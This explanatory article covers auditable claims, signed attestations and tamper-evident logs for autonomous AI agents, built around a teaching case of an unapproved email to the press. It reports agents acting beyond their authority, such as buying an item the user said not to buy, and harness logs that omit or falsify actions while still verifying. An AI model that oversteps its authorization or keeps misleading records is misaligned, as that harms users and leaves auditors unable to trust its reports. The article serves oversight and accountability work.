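# Scoped attestations and audit records for autonomous AI agents

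## What are attestations and audit records, and why do AI agents need them?

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools such as email, code or payment services, with little step-by-step human direction. An audit record is a stored entry or log meant to show what an agent did and under whose authority. An attestation is a signed statement in which a named party declares that it checked or observed a stated property of a named thing, for example that a certain version of an agent passed a certain test, or that a server delivered a certain email. People use both when they have to decide something about an agent's action that they did not witness, often who allowed it and who pays.

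*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) presents a teaching case about such a dispute. A firm runs an agent that summarizes the documents in a folder and emails them. The firm assures outsiders that somebody approves each email before it leaves the company. On 6 March 2026, the agent emails an attachment to press@example.net. The agent's own log contains a confirmation, entered in its chat window under the account of a user called Alvarez. The firm's mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, has logged the delivery. But the authorization server, a separate system that issues the agent's permissions (called "grants", each of which can name the exact action it allows), has no grant that covers this email. Nobody doubts the delivery, but whether Alvarez allowed it depends on whether a click recorded only by the agent's own interface counts as permission, which a closer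 reading of the log entry will not settle.

In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel, who teaches artificial intelligence at the University of the Cumberlands, gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it anyway. The retailer can show an order from the user's account, the agent's provider can show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service can show the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none connects the charge to the task. Banks already seem to have this problem. Bonk (2026), in *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts*, cites sources at several banks who describe agents acting independently of their users' instructions. A bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorized, according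 to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026).

According to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's briefing, Regulation E, the US federal rule on electronic transfers from consumer accounts, presumes that a consumer who gave an agent payment credentials authorized the transfer, even if the agent went beyond what the consumer intended. The briefing describes disputes between user and bank as largely settled and identifies the main risk as disputes between the user and the platform that started the payment. Evidence of what the user asked for could matter a good deal in those disputes.

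### What an agent's log contains

A language model produces text, so it needs other software to send an email. It asks for the email to be sent by writing a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and the values to use with it, such as a recipient and an attachment. The harness, the software that runs the agent, reads the call, passes it to the mail system or the payment service, and returns the result to the model. The harness usually writes the log too.

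Zhao prints two sample entries. The one for an undisputed email, tx-19, lists the agent's name and version (doc-agent/2.4.1), the user it acted for, the tool, the recipient, a fingerprint of the attachment, the time, a grant number, and the server that issued the grant. An auditor can look up the grant in the authorization server's own log, which shows that Alvarez approved the same recipient and attachment at 10:02:11, three seconds before the agent's entry and four seconds before the gateway logged the delivery. The entry for the disputed email, tx-23, has a confirmation with a user's name and a time instead of a grant number, and there is no second log to check that confirmation against.

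An attestation is always signed, but an audit record need not be. The issuer signs the attestation, the verifier checks it, and the relying party acts on the result. An attestation about a single agent action is a receipt. For example, if the mail gateway signed a statement that it had delivered a file with a given fingerprint to press@example.net on 6 March, the gateway would be the issuer of a receipt, an auditor might be the verifier, and the client whose documents went to the press would be a relying party. One organization can fill several of these roles at once, and a relying party should want to know when it does, because a receipt from the harness can have exactly the same format as one from the gateway.

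### Hashes and signatures

The fingerprint in those entries is a cryptographic hash. A hash function computes a short string of fixed length from a file of any length. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single character gives a different one. Two files could share a hash, since there are far more possible files than strings, but with a sound function nobody can find such a pair in practice. So a log can hold the hash of an attachment instead of the attachment itself, and whoever later produces the file can show that it is the same one. The hash doesn't show whether the file was confidential or whether it was the right one to send.

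A digital signature needs a pair of keys, a private key *sk* that the signer keeps secret and a public key *pk* that anyone may have. To sign a message *m*, the signer computes *s* = Sign(*sk*, H(*m*)), where H is the hash function. Anyone with the public key can then run Verify(*pk*, H(*m*), *s*), which returns "yes" if the holder of *sk* signed exactly that message and "no" if so much as a comma has changed since. (Many logs combine the two tools in a hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the one before it.)

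The arithmetic identifies the signer only if the private key has stayed private and the person checking has a good reason to connect the public key with a name. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), a reference document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, uses the term "trust anchor" for a key that a party has decided in advance to accept. A trust anchor also comes with data that limit the kinds of information on which the key's owner is an authority. For example, a record signed with a mail gateway's key may be excellent evidence of what mail went out but no evidence of who approved it.

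### Three older practices

Attestations about agents borrow from three established practices, which do not use the word "attestation" in quite the same way.

In professional assurance, a practitioner, typically an accountant, tests a statement against criteria fixed in advance and reports to the people who will rely on it. The general standard for matters other than historical accounts is *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). It remains current, with narrow amendments on the use of outside experts (IAASB, 2026) for engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026. The standard distinguishes the subject matter (for instance, the emails an agent sent in March), the criteria (the firm's written policy on approvals), and the outcome of measuring the emails against the policy (the firm's statement that they all complied). In an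 "attestation engagement", someone other than the practitioner measures the subject matter against the criteria, and the practitioner concludes whether the outcome is free of material misstatement. The practitioner can give two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives an opinion. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work and reports only whether anything came up that suggests a material misstatement.

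The part of the standard that bears most directly on agents applies before the work begins. A practitioner may accept an engagement only after establishing that these preconditions are present:

- The parties have suitable roles and responsibilities, and the subject matter is appropriate.
- The criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and the intended users of the report will have access to them.
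- The practitioner expects to be able to obtain the evidence that a conclusion needs.
- The conclusion will appear in a written report, and the engagement has a rational purpose.

If one of these preconditions is missing and the client cannot fix it, the practitioner must decline, unless the law compels the work, in which case the report may not claim to follow the standard. The practitioner must also decline if the client restricts the work so much that the practitioner expects to reach no conclusion. The firm's statement, "a person approves every external email", would not meet the preconditions as written because it contains no criterion for approval. A click in a chat window, a grant from a server and a manager's standing permission might each count. Zhao applies the preconditions to agents, using the policy as the criteria, the actions and the period as the subject matter, and the logs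 as the evidence. The adaptation leaves out materiality, sampling and the auditor's independence, all of which a professional engagement would have to address, so the resulting verdict is not an assurance opinion.

Remote attestation can help a machine decide whether to deal with another, as when a hospital's server must decide whether to send patient records to another computer. The computer being examined, called the "attester", produces evidence about itself, such as measurements of the software it has loaded, often using protected hardware. A verifier compares the evidence with reference values under a policy and issues an attestation result. The relying party, here the hospital's server, then applies its own policy to that result. Birkholz and colleagues compare one version of this process to a passport. The citizen is the attester, the birth certificate is the evidence, the passport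 agency is the verifier, and the immigration desk is the relying party, which can find the passport genuine and still refuse entry. They also distinguish trust, a choice someone makes about a system, from trustworthiness, a quality of the system that can inform that choice. A successful attestation means that a machine is in a good state "for some value of 'good'", as they put it, and whoever wrote the policy defines "good".

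The third practice concerns how people build software. Developers have long signed the programs they release, but a bare signature on a file conveys only one bit of information, and the signer and verifier have to agree beforehand whether it means, for example, "we made this" or "this is fit for use". SLSA's *Software attestations*, part of a framework for securing the software supply chain, describes how to state the meaning explicitly. A software attestation has a subject (the file), a predicate (the claim about the file, such as the command that built it and the components that went in), and a signature, which now shows only who made the statement. in-toto, a related project, supplies a format for such claims, and its *Statement layer specification* has the issuer identify the subject by its hash and name the type of claim. In SLSA's scheme, users still have to decide whether to trust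 the platform that built the software before it makes sense to compare the build record with what they expected.

The term "issuer" avoids confusion because remote attestation and SLSA use "attester" differently. In remote attestation, the attester is the machine being examined and the verifier issues the result, whereas in SLSA the attester is the party that signs.

### What agents change

Each of these practices separates, to some degree, what is being examined from whoever or whatever produces the evidence. Auditors check confirmations from third parties against a company's books. In a computer that attests to its own state, each layer of software normally measures the next layer before that layer starts, so no layer measures itself. For software builds, the build platform generates the record.

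With AI agents, the separation between the actor and the record keeper tends to disappear. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) audited sixteen agent frameworks and found that in every one, the harness, which is the software that runs the agent, was the only writer of the record. Thirteen kept nothing that an outsider could check without trusting the harness. The other three kept an append-only log, but the harness wrote that too. A language model read the source code, which may be a reason for caution, but it had to quote the file and line for each verdict, and a second vendor's model also found no framework that met the test.

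Approvals have the same weakness. Companies commonly have one person approve a payment and another make it, and keep a separate record of the approval, but an agent often records its own approvals, as with tx-23. Even a permission from a separate system may be too broad to help. Many websites use OAuth, a protocol in which a user's approval gives an application an access token, and the user may have given that approval weeks ago. In the Fortune example, the retailer sees a usable token and completes the sale, while the instruction not to buy stays inside the agent provider's systems.

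Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is one attempt to link a purchase to the user's instructions, using signed "mandates". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), an Intent Mandate records the user's specific instructions to the agent, and a Cart Mandate confirms the particular purchase. Luitel notes in Stuff's *An AI agent spent your money can anyone prove you authorised it* (2026) that the protocol doesn't settle who bears a loss or how long each company must keep the evidence. Someone also has to translate the user's words into limits that a machine can enforce, and may do it badly. Luitel would therefore have the provider keep the original request, so that investigators can compare it with those limits.

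*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes agents that acquire credentials, start other agents and take irreversible actions at machine speed, mostly without continuous human supervision. Requiring a person to approve every action slows the agent to a human pace and, as Zhao warns, may invite automation bias, the habit of going along with whatever the machine proposes. Zhao's alternative is to approve a limited batch of actions through the authorization server. With either approach, much of the scrutiny will come after the agent has acted, when the records may be all that is left to examine.

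Otsuka and colleagues also point out that the same model can produce different outputs from the same input, so proof of an agent's identity does not guarantee its behavior. How much this weakens an attestation depends on the claim. It hardly affects "version 2.4.1 was running on 6 March", but it greatly weakens "version 2.4.1 does not email journalists", because even a thousand test runs without such an email would not prove that claim.

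### What a valid signature leaves open

If the harness had signed its entry for tx-23, a valid signature would show that the holder of a certain key signed those exact bytes. It would not show that the entry is true, because a harness can also sign a false entry. Dai and colleagues made a harness record false information, and the seal it computed over its own record still verified.

A record can also be incomplete even if every line in it is true. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, accepts one tool call per turn. If the model's reply contains three, the harness rejects the whole reply and requests a single call. The saved record omits both the reply and the rejection. Dai and colleagues ran the unmodified software with one vendor's model and found tool calls missing from the records of 19 of 28 runs, either for this reason or after the harness rejected an argument in a call.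 The IAASB's definition of a misstatement includes omissions, so an accountant would have to consider the missing calls. A signature check cannot detect them because it checks only the bytes it receives.

Whether a record is relevant depends on the question being asked. The entry for tx-23 may be true and complete, since the chat window did log a confirmation under Alvarez's account. But the firm's policy requires a grant that names the recipient and the attachment, and a confirmation is not a grant. (Even a grant would not show what Alvarez understood.) A test report on version 2.4.0 is also irrelevant if version 2.4.1 sent the email, as is the payment service's record in the shirt case, because it proves a charge that nobody disputes.

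## What must a claim about an agent name before anyone can check it?

Nobody can tell whether a record is relevant until somebody has fixed the question that the record is supposed to answer. Zhao calls a claim about an agent "auditable" when it specifies four things:

- the policy, including its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records that would settle the claim, which must be obtainable from named writers
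- the decision rule, which states what the records must show for each possible verdict

The parties have to agree on all four before anyone reads a record. Otherwise, a firm that finds an email without a grant could decide afterward that a click in the chat window had counted as approval. The list includes who writes the records because an auditor's trust in a record depends on who wrote it and who could have changed it.

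"Our agent is safe" may well be true, but no log could settle it because it doesn't define unsafe behavior or identify a version of the agent or a period. An accountant would reject the claim for much the same reason, since the IAASB rules out "vague descriptions of expectations" as criteria and wants criteria that different practitioners can apply with reasonably consistent results. "A person approves every external email" is better because it names a kind of action, but it still doesn't specify a policy version, a period, a record or who writes the record.

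Including all four elements is not enough if the entries are blank or useless. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) tested a format for recording how an organization settled a contested question, such as whether it may release an image. Automatic validation rejected every test record from which Brandes had deleted a required field, but it accepted one in which the claim, rule, scope and limits were present but blank. A person still has to read the entries and judge whether they are specific enough to use.

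### The three verdicts

Many claims about agents have the form "every action of a certain kind met a certain policy". For these, Zhao's decision rule returns one of three verdicts:

- Contradicted: the records establish that the agent took at least one action within the scope that violated the policy. If the violation consists of an absence, such as a missing grant, the record that should hold the grant must be complete for the relevant period.
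- Supported: there is evidence that the records captured every action within the scope, and each of those actions conforms.
- Undecidable: neither of the above holds. The auditor then names the record that is missing.

The first two verdicts demand very different amounts of evidence. A claim about every email is false if a single email breaks the policy, so an auditor who can prove one violation may stop there, even if half of the other records are gone. Support is harder. Suppose the auditor has matched 499 emails to 499 valid grants. If the agent sent 499 emails, the claim is true, and if it sent a 500th without a grant, the claim is false. The 499 matches are the same in both cases, so the auditor needs evidence about how many emails there were, which is what "coverage" means. (Zhao also proves, under an explicit model, that records written only by the audited party can never supply it.)

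Contradicting a claim can also require complete records, though of a different kind. To show that no grant covered an email, the auditor must know that the grant log is complete for the period when somebody could have issued one.

This rule is stricter than ordinary auditing, where practitioners work from samples and ignore immaterial errors. Here, one unapproved email in ten thousand contradicts the claim. A buyer might reasonably care more about the rate, and a firm could instead claim that at least 99.9% of its agent's emails met the policy. That claim could be auditable, but it would need its own decision rule, because one exception would not refute it. It would still need coverage, since calculating the rate requires knowing the total number of emails.

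"Our agent is safe" is not an auditable claim. Even an auditable claim can turn out to be undecidable, for example if a server loses a log that everyone expected to be available.

### What a record needs for a single action

The verdict "undecidable" comes from earlier work by some of the same researchers on single actions. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that reads customer records and sends an email that, according to the recipient, disclosed something it should not have. They argue that a defensible verdict on such an action has five parts, each with its own requirement for the record.

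| Dimension | The auditor's question | How a record can fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The log shows a database call but not the query or the data that came back |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The log shows the email but not that a policy check had blocked an earlier version |
| Policy checkability | Did the action comply? | The log has no field for approvals |
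| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The log shows the agent that made the call but not the agent that delegated the task |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the evidence? | Somebody could have edited the entries without leaving a trace |

The framework has measures for each dimension. Those for action recoverability include the share of relevant actions that appear in the record and the share of necessary fields kept for each recorded action. A log that lists every tool call but records only its name can score 100% on the first measure and close to zero on the second.

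For policy checkability, Nian and colleagues prove that a policy is undecidable if some field it requires is missing from every entry that could help to decide it, however many events the log holds. This is slightly too strong as stated. Suppose a policy requires a grant that names both the recipient and the attachment of an email. If a complete grant log contains nothing for that recipient, the email violates the policy whatever was attached, so a missing attachment hash changes nothing. In practice, though, a developer who leaves out an approval field makes a whole class of later questions unanswerable.

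Recording the fields seems to take little computing time. A gate from the same research group, which checks each tool call before it runs and records the full arguments and the policy decision, added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. But Nian and colleagues have not fully audited any one system along all five dimensions, and they don't say what score is high enough. For now, the framework is more useful as a list of questions. They suggest that developers publish the answers on an "Auditability Card", along with the answer to a sixth question about what happens when logs go missing.

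### The email claim, worked through

Zhao returns to the firm whose agent emailed press@example.net and rewrites its assurance in auditable form: whenever the agent emailed an attachment to someone outside the firm in March 2026, the email met policy P-7, version 3. Zhao constructed the records for teaching and ran no agent, so the case illustrates the method without testing it. These are the four elements:

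- Policy: under P-7, version 3, each email with an attachment that leaves the firm must fall within a grant from the authorization server that names the recipient and the attachment's hash. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the email goes out. Grants that the agent obtains on its own behalf do not count.
- Actions and period: emails with an attachment that the agent sent to external addresses from 1 to 31 March 2026.
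- Records and writers: the agent's log, which the agent writes; the grant log, which the authorization server writes; and the delivery log, which the mail gateway writes.
- Decision rule: the three verdicts above. The gateway's log, if complete for March, is the evidence of coverage, and the server's log should hold each grant.

The verdict depends on what the auditor has in hand, and Zhao goes through five situations.

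In the first, the auditor has only the agent's configuration. It shows that the agent may email any domain, although its task involves a single outside lawyer, and that somebody has set up an approval step. The broad email permission may be worth fixing. But the configuration shows only what the agent could do and contains no emails, so the auditor can't determine whether the claim about March is true.

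In the second case, the auditor has all three records of the undisputed email, tx-19, which agree on the recipient and the attachment's hash. This email met P-7. The auditor still can't decide the claim about March, because they haven't yet matched every other delivery in the gateway's log to a grant.

The third situation is the disputed email, tx-23, which appears in both the agent's log and the gateway's but has no grant in the server's. If the server's log is complete, the email violated P-7 and contradicts the March claim. The auditor can reach that verdict without looking at any other email. The verdict doesn't show that Alvarez did not want the email sent, or that anyone is legally at fault.

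In the fourth case, the agent's entry for the email tx-31 names no grant and lacks the identifier that would link it to other records, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour when it moved its storage. The auditor can't tell whether there was a grant, so the verdict on this email is undecidable. Reporting a violation would wrongly treat the missing records as evidence that the email was not approved. Zhao would have the auditor report the lost log separately, as a failure of record-keeping.

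The lost hour could also undermine the finding about tx-23, which depends on a complete grant log for the whole period when somebody could have approved the email. If the lost hour came before the agent sent tx-23 on the afternoon of 6 March, the log might have lost a grant for that email, and the March claim would also become undecidable. Zhao gives no date for tx-31, but its number suggests that the agent sent it after tx-23, when a new grant would have come too late to authorize tx-23.

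In the fifth situation, the agent's log has valid signatures and an unbroken hash chain, and it lists three external emails with attachments. The gateway's log lists four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the extra email by a route that its log does not cover, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. No grant matches the extra email, so the agent violated P-7 if it sent the email. If a person sent it, the email falls outside the claim. The verdict is undecidable until another record identifies the sender. The gateway could identify senders in future by recording which program submitted each email.

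Across the five situations, tx-23 contradicts the March claim, while tx-31 and the fourth email remain undecided. Without tx-23, the claim would be undecidable, and each gap would show something the firm should start recording. Zhao also suggests that the gateway check for a grant before delivering anything, which would have stopped tx-23 from leaving the firm.

### Why a click is not a grant

The verdict on tx-23 depends on the difference between a confirmation in the agent's interface and a grant from the authorization server, though both may begin with the same person pressing a button.

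Kasselman (2026), in *AI-Auth*, a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), describes how a user gives an agent permission through OAuth. The user's browser goes to the authorization server, where the user signs in and approves the requested access. The server then sends the agent a code, which the agent exchanges for a token. If a question comes up in the middle of a task, the server can send a notification to the user's phone. In both cases the server receives the approval directly and can keep its own record of it. Confirmations that an agent framework collects during a task "do not by themselves constitute authorization" under the draft, and the agent must tie them to a grant. (A working group has adopted the draft and a successor has replaced it, according to the IETF's *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* page. Zhao works from the successor, which keeps this rule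 but, as a draft, creates no legal duty.)

The other difference is what the person approved. A grant under P-7 has to name the recipient and the attachment, but nothing in the agent's entry for tx-23 ties the confirmation to either. Alvarez may have seen a message that read "Send the summary?" with no address in it.

Grants do not do this automatically. As Kasselman notes, an ordinary access token typically works for many transactions. A firm with a looser policy than P-7 could have genuine grants that contain almost no information about a particular email.

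European payment law already requires this kind of binding, which it calls "dynamic linking". Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), when a customer has to authenticate an electronic payment, the bank must make the customer aware of the amount and the payee, the authentication code must be specific to both, and changing either invalidates the code. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) apply the same idea to agents in *Approve What, Exactly?*. They argue that an approval protects an action only if a compromised agent could not have produced the approval and the approval commits to exactly the action that then takes place.

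Current software mostly falls short of this. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten programs that run agents. By their reading of the interfaces, none produces an approval record that a third party could verify. They were able to measure whether an action could change after approval in eight of the programs, and in four it could.

What the approver sees on the screen also matters. If the agent writes the description, the person approves that description, which may not match the action. Kodathala and colleagues had 15 language models act as approvers. The models caught 30% of the harmful requests without a trusted display and 98% when separate software generated the display from the actual tool call. With that display, they also refused 16% of similar-looking harmless requests, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. The experiment involved no human approvers, so it doesn't show how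 often Alvarez would have noticed a strange address.

A firm could write a version 4 of P-7 that accepts clicks in the chat window. The lack of a grant would then no longer be enough to make an email like tx-23 a violation. But the agent's own log would be the only evidence of the click, so an outsider would have little reason to call the new claim supported.

### Five common claims

Zhao applies the method to six claims that operators often make. The table gives the first five. The sixth concerns test results, which raise separate problems.

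| Claim as stated | Evidence that settles it | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| "The deployed agent is the one we documented." | Identifiers in the record of the run for the model, its tool definitions and each control, such as the approval gate, all matching the versions in force | Whether the model's documentation covers the controls around it |
| "Every external action is logged." | An entry for each action with its arguments and a linking identifier, compared in both directions with an independent record that every such action must reach | Whether some action bypassed every recorded path |
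| "A person approves every external transmission." | For each transmission, a grant that a user approved, that covers the arguments and that was valid at the time | What the approver understood; who is legally responsible |
| "The agent follows policy P." | The text and version of the policy in force, applied to the evidence for the two previous claims | Rules about meaning, such as "discloses no identifying information" |
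| "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof." | Signatures and hash chain that verify against keys and a checkpoint held by another party, plus a comparison with a record that the agent does not write | Whether the log is tamper-proof; events that no second record covers |

The claim that an agent follows a policy depends on the two claims above it. If the log omits some actions, or nobody can show who approved an action, the auditor can't establish that every action complied, even if the policy is clear.

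Comparing the logs in both directions finds two different problems. An entry in the agent's log with no match in the gateway's log suggests that the agent recorded something that did not happen. Checking the gateway's log against the agent's log reveals actions that the agent's log omits, like the fourth email. An auditor who does only the first check could approve a log with most of its entries missing.

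### Policies that need judgment

The definition works best for what Nian and colleagues call structural policies, which a machine can check, such as "this tool requires prior approval from a user". But many promises that customers care about, such as "discloses no identifying information", are semantic, meaning that they depend on what a text conveys.

Suppose the agent emails a summary that leaves out a patient's name but mentions that she is the only heart surgeon in a town of 4,000 people. Two careful auditors with the policy, the full email and complete logs might still disagree about whether the email identifies her, because that depends on what the recipient already knows. Zhao lists such rules as out of reach, and Nian and colleagues leave them as an open problem. The verdict "undecidable" also fits poorly, because it requires the auditor to name a missing record and none is missing.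 The claim lacks a decision rule that different people would apply in the same way.

A firm can try to replace the semantic policy with a structural one. Nian and colleagues give the example of a rule that forbids external network calls after an agent accesses a certain class of data, unless the agent has sanitized the data first. An auditor can check compliance with that rule from a log, but the check would show only whether a sanitizing step took place. The sentence about the heart surgeon might pass through that step unchanged.

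The claim could instead be about a person's judgment, for example that a named reviewer read each attachment before it was sent and concluded, under version 2 of the firm's guidance, that it identified nobody. Records could support this claim even if the reviewer was sometimes wrong. Its value to an outsider depends on whether the reviewer wrote down the reasons. Brandes argues that the record of such a decision should let a reader explain it, see its limits, work through it again (or see why that is impossible) and challenge it. Organizations often record much less. In 18 of 25 statements that online platforms had published to justify restrictions on content, Brandes found no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule. Brandes used a language model to code the statements and checked its results.

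Semantic policies may still be auditable. The IAASB asks for reasonably consistent evaluation but does not require that a machine be able to do it. If trained reviewers working separately agreed about nearly all of a sample of emails, the policy might be good enough to audit, with the disagreement rate reported beside the verdict. Nobody seems to have tried this for agents.

### Batches and sequences

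P-7 allows one grant to list several documents, by hash, for one recipient, although "a person approves every external email" could be read to require a person to look at each email. Approving actions one at a time risks automation bias, and Zhao argues that a batch remains checkable as long as the grant names what is in it. An auditor can match each email to the recipient and to one of the listed hashes, just as with a single approval.

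How much a batch approval proves depends on which details it fixes. The European payment rules also allow batches, but the code must be specific to the total amount and the specified payees. As worded, this does not fix how much each payee receives, so money could be moved from one payee to another without changing the total or the list. P-7 is tighter because it fixes every attachment. Long lists are also a practical problem. According to a question submitted to the European Banking Authority, a single payment file might contain thousands of different account numbers. A bank's software can bind an approval to all of them, but the person who approves the file has probably not read them all.

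Batches also make violations harder to prove. To show that an email had no grant, the auditor needs a complete grant log for the whole period when someone could have issued one. If grants last for 60 days, the log for an email sent on 1 March must go back to the end of December, whereas with one-day grants it only has to go back a day. A policy that allows batches should therefore limit how long a grant stays valid. As Zhao describes it, P-7 sets no such limit.

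Neither batch nor single approvals deal with actions that are harmless separately but harmful together. Suppose Alvarez approves an email to a journalist with an anonymous account of a legal dispute, and two days later approves another to the same journalist with a list of the firm's clients. Each email falls within a grant, so both meet P-7, yet the journalist can now guess who the dispute is about. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes a different approval screen. It would repeat the user's original restriction word for word, show the exact tool, file and recipient as a monitor recorded them, and describe the combined effect of the new action and the earlier ones, with links to the evidence. This could help Alvarez decide whether to approve the second email. An auditor checking afterwards would still need a policy about sequences of emails, because P-7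 only covers them one by one.

### Claims that are too narrow

The easiest way to make a claim checkable is to narrow it, but a firm can narrow it too much. The P-7 claim excludes emails without attachments, so it could still be judged supported if the agent pasted a confidential document into the body of an email. A client who wants to know whether the agent can send documents to strangers might read too much into that verdict.

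Zhao's definition allows this, because it requires a claim to be specific, and "every email with an attachment that the agent sent on 4 March met P-7" is very specific. The IAASB's standard for accountants goes further. It requires criteria to be relevant to the decisions of the people who will use the report, and not to omit factors that could reasonably be expected to affect those decisions. Criteria designed for a single engagement are unsuitable if they produce a report that misleads its intended users. When an engagement covers only one part of a larger subject, the practitioner may need to ask whether the client has left out more significant parts with worse results. For the P-7 claim, the practitioner would ask how many emails the agent sent without attachments, and what was in them.

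Even if the claim is fixed before the audit, the firm can read its own logs before it calls an auditor and choose a scope that avoids known problems. A firm that already knows about tx-23 could propose a claim that covers only the second half of March. This would be harder if the firm published the claim in February, before the agent had sent any of the emails, or if the client chose the scope. The IAASB considers an engagement more likely to have a rational purpose if the intended users selected or helped select the criteria.

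Once the work has begun, the standard also bars a practitioner from agreeing to new terms without a reasonable justification, or from disregarding evidence obtained before the change. A lack of evidence is not an acceptable reason to move from reasonable to limited assurance. If auditors of agents adopted the same rule, a firm whose auditor had found tx-23 could not remove the finding by narrowing the claim to exclude it. Zhao's worksheet offers a simpler protection. It keeps the firm's original sentence, "A person approves every external email", above the narrower claim that the auditor checked, so a client who sees both can ask about the difference.

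## What does a signed, tamper-evident log prove?

In Zhao's March case, the agent's log could have valid signatures and an unbroken hash chain and still list three emails where the mail gateway's log listed four. Signatures and hash chains protect an entry only after someone has written it, and even then the protection depends on what the reader has besides the log. A log is "tamper-evident" if readers can detect changes to it, but the cryptography doesn't prevent those changes.

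In this example, a log has four entries, e1 to e4, each recording one email. The harness writes the log, and the firm holds the signing key. Entry e3 records the email to press@example.net, which the firm later wants to hide.

### Building the log

In a hash chain, the harness computes a hash for each entry from the entry itself and the previous hash (the sign ‖ joins two strings end to end):

- h1 = H(e1)
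- h2 = H(h1 ‖ e2)
- h3 = H(h2 ‖ e3)
- h4 = H(h3 ‖ e4)

Every entry affects h4, so one signature on h4 covers the whole log. A verifier with the four entries recomputes h1 to h4 and checks the signature on h4. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), a draft format for agent records, also includes the time of the action and the agent's identifier in each hash. Under this format, the verifier checks that a record's content matches its content hash, that its chain hash follows from that content hash and the previous chain hash, that its signature is valid, and that its sequence number is one higher than the previous record's.

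A chain is slow to check. To show that e1 belongs to the log that ends in h4, the firm has to supply everything in between. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, estimated that a chain of 80 million events might need 800 MB of data to prove that it contains one of them. Their prototype needed 3 KB, because it arranged the hashes in a Merkle tree, where each hash above the bottom row covers the two below it. For the four emails, the tree looks like this, under the rules that Laurie, Messeri and Stradling give in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*:

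- L1 = H(0 ‖ e1), and likewise L2, L3 and L4 for the other entries
- P = H(1 ‖ L1 ‖ L2)
- Q = H(1 ‖ L3 ‖ L4)
- R4 = H(1 ‖ P ‖ Q)

The top hash, R4, is the root. The 0 or 1 at the start of each input marks it as an entry or a pair of hashes, so nobody can pass off one as the other.

To prove to a client that e3 is in the log without showing the other emails, the firm sends e3 with an inclusion proof, which consists of L4 and P. The client computes L3 from e3, then Q from L3 and L4, then the root from P and Q, and compares the result with the root the firm signed. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof.

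A consistency proof shows that a log has only been added to. Suppose the client saw the log when it had three entries and kept its root, R3 = H(1 ‖ P ‖ L3). The firm later presents R4 and sends P, L3 and L4. The client recomputes R3 from P and L3, and then R4 from the same two hashes and L4. If both match, the first three entries are the same in both versions.

A checkpoint is a signed statement of the log's size and root. (A chain can have one too, with h4 in place of the root.) It is most useful when somebody outside the firm keeps a copy that the firm can't replace. That person doesn't need to see any emails, because a root is typically only 32 bytes long. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, suggest that machines write each other's latest hashes into their own logs, so that nobody can rewrite one log without contradicting the others.

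### Attacks on the four entries

If somebody without the signing key changes the recipient in e3, h3 changes and therefore so does h4, and the signature on h4 no longer verifies. Deleting e3 from the middle also fails, because the verifier now combines e4 with h2 instead of h3 and gets the wrong result. If the harness had signed each entry separately instead of chaining them, the three remaining signatures would still be valid, and only a gap in the sequence numbers could reveal the deletion.

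Cutting entries off the end of the log is much easier. The attacker deletes e3 and e4 and leaves e1, e2 and the signature that the harness made on h2 at the time. Every check succeeds, because the log is the same as it was before the agent sent the third email. An outside checkpoint exposes the cut only if it covers at least one of the deleted entries. Entries added after the last checkpoint are unprotected against this attack, so a firm that issues a checkpoint once a month can lose up to a month of records undetected.

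*A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026), another draft format, sets rules for reporting whether the end of a log is missing. A verifier without an authenticated checkpoint must report that this is unknown, and may not report that nothing is missing. If the log conflicts with an authenticated checkpoint, the verifier must report the conflict but not a cause, since a deletion, a second version of the log or a signing error could each produce it. An unauthenticated checkpoint can't establish a conflict, because otherwise anyone could use a fake checkpoint to accuse a firm of deleting records.

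Unlike an outsider, the firm has the key, so it can replace the press address in e3, recompute h3 and h4, sign the new h4 and present a log that passes every check. Examining the new log won't reveal the change, because an honest firm whose agent had sent the altered email would have produced the same log. But a client who kept R3 or R4 will find that the new entries don't produce the old root. Nobody can detect the change if the firm rewrites the log before anyone outside has a checkpoint that covers e3.

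Schneier and Kelsey designed their scheme for an honest machine that an attacker later takes over. The machine shares a starting key with a trusted computer. After each entry, it replaces the key with its hash and erases the old key. An attacker who arrives after e4 can't work backward to the key for e3, so the trusted computer will detect any change to e3 when it checks the log. The scheme doesn't help against a firm that is dishonest from the beginning, since the firm can save a copy of the starting key. No scheme protects the entries the machine writes after the takeover, because the attacker controls what it records.

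### Different histories for different readers

The firm can also keep two logs. It shows the client all four entries and shows the auditor a version in which e3 records a harmless email. Both logs are append-only and have valid signatures, so the client and the auditor each receive inclusion and consistency proofs that verify. Neither can detect this attack alone, which is called a split view, or equivocation.

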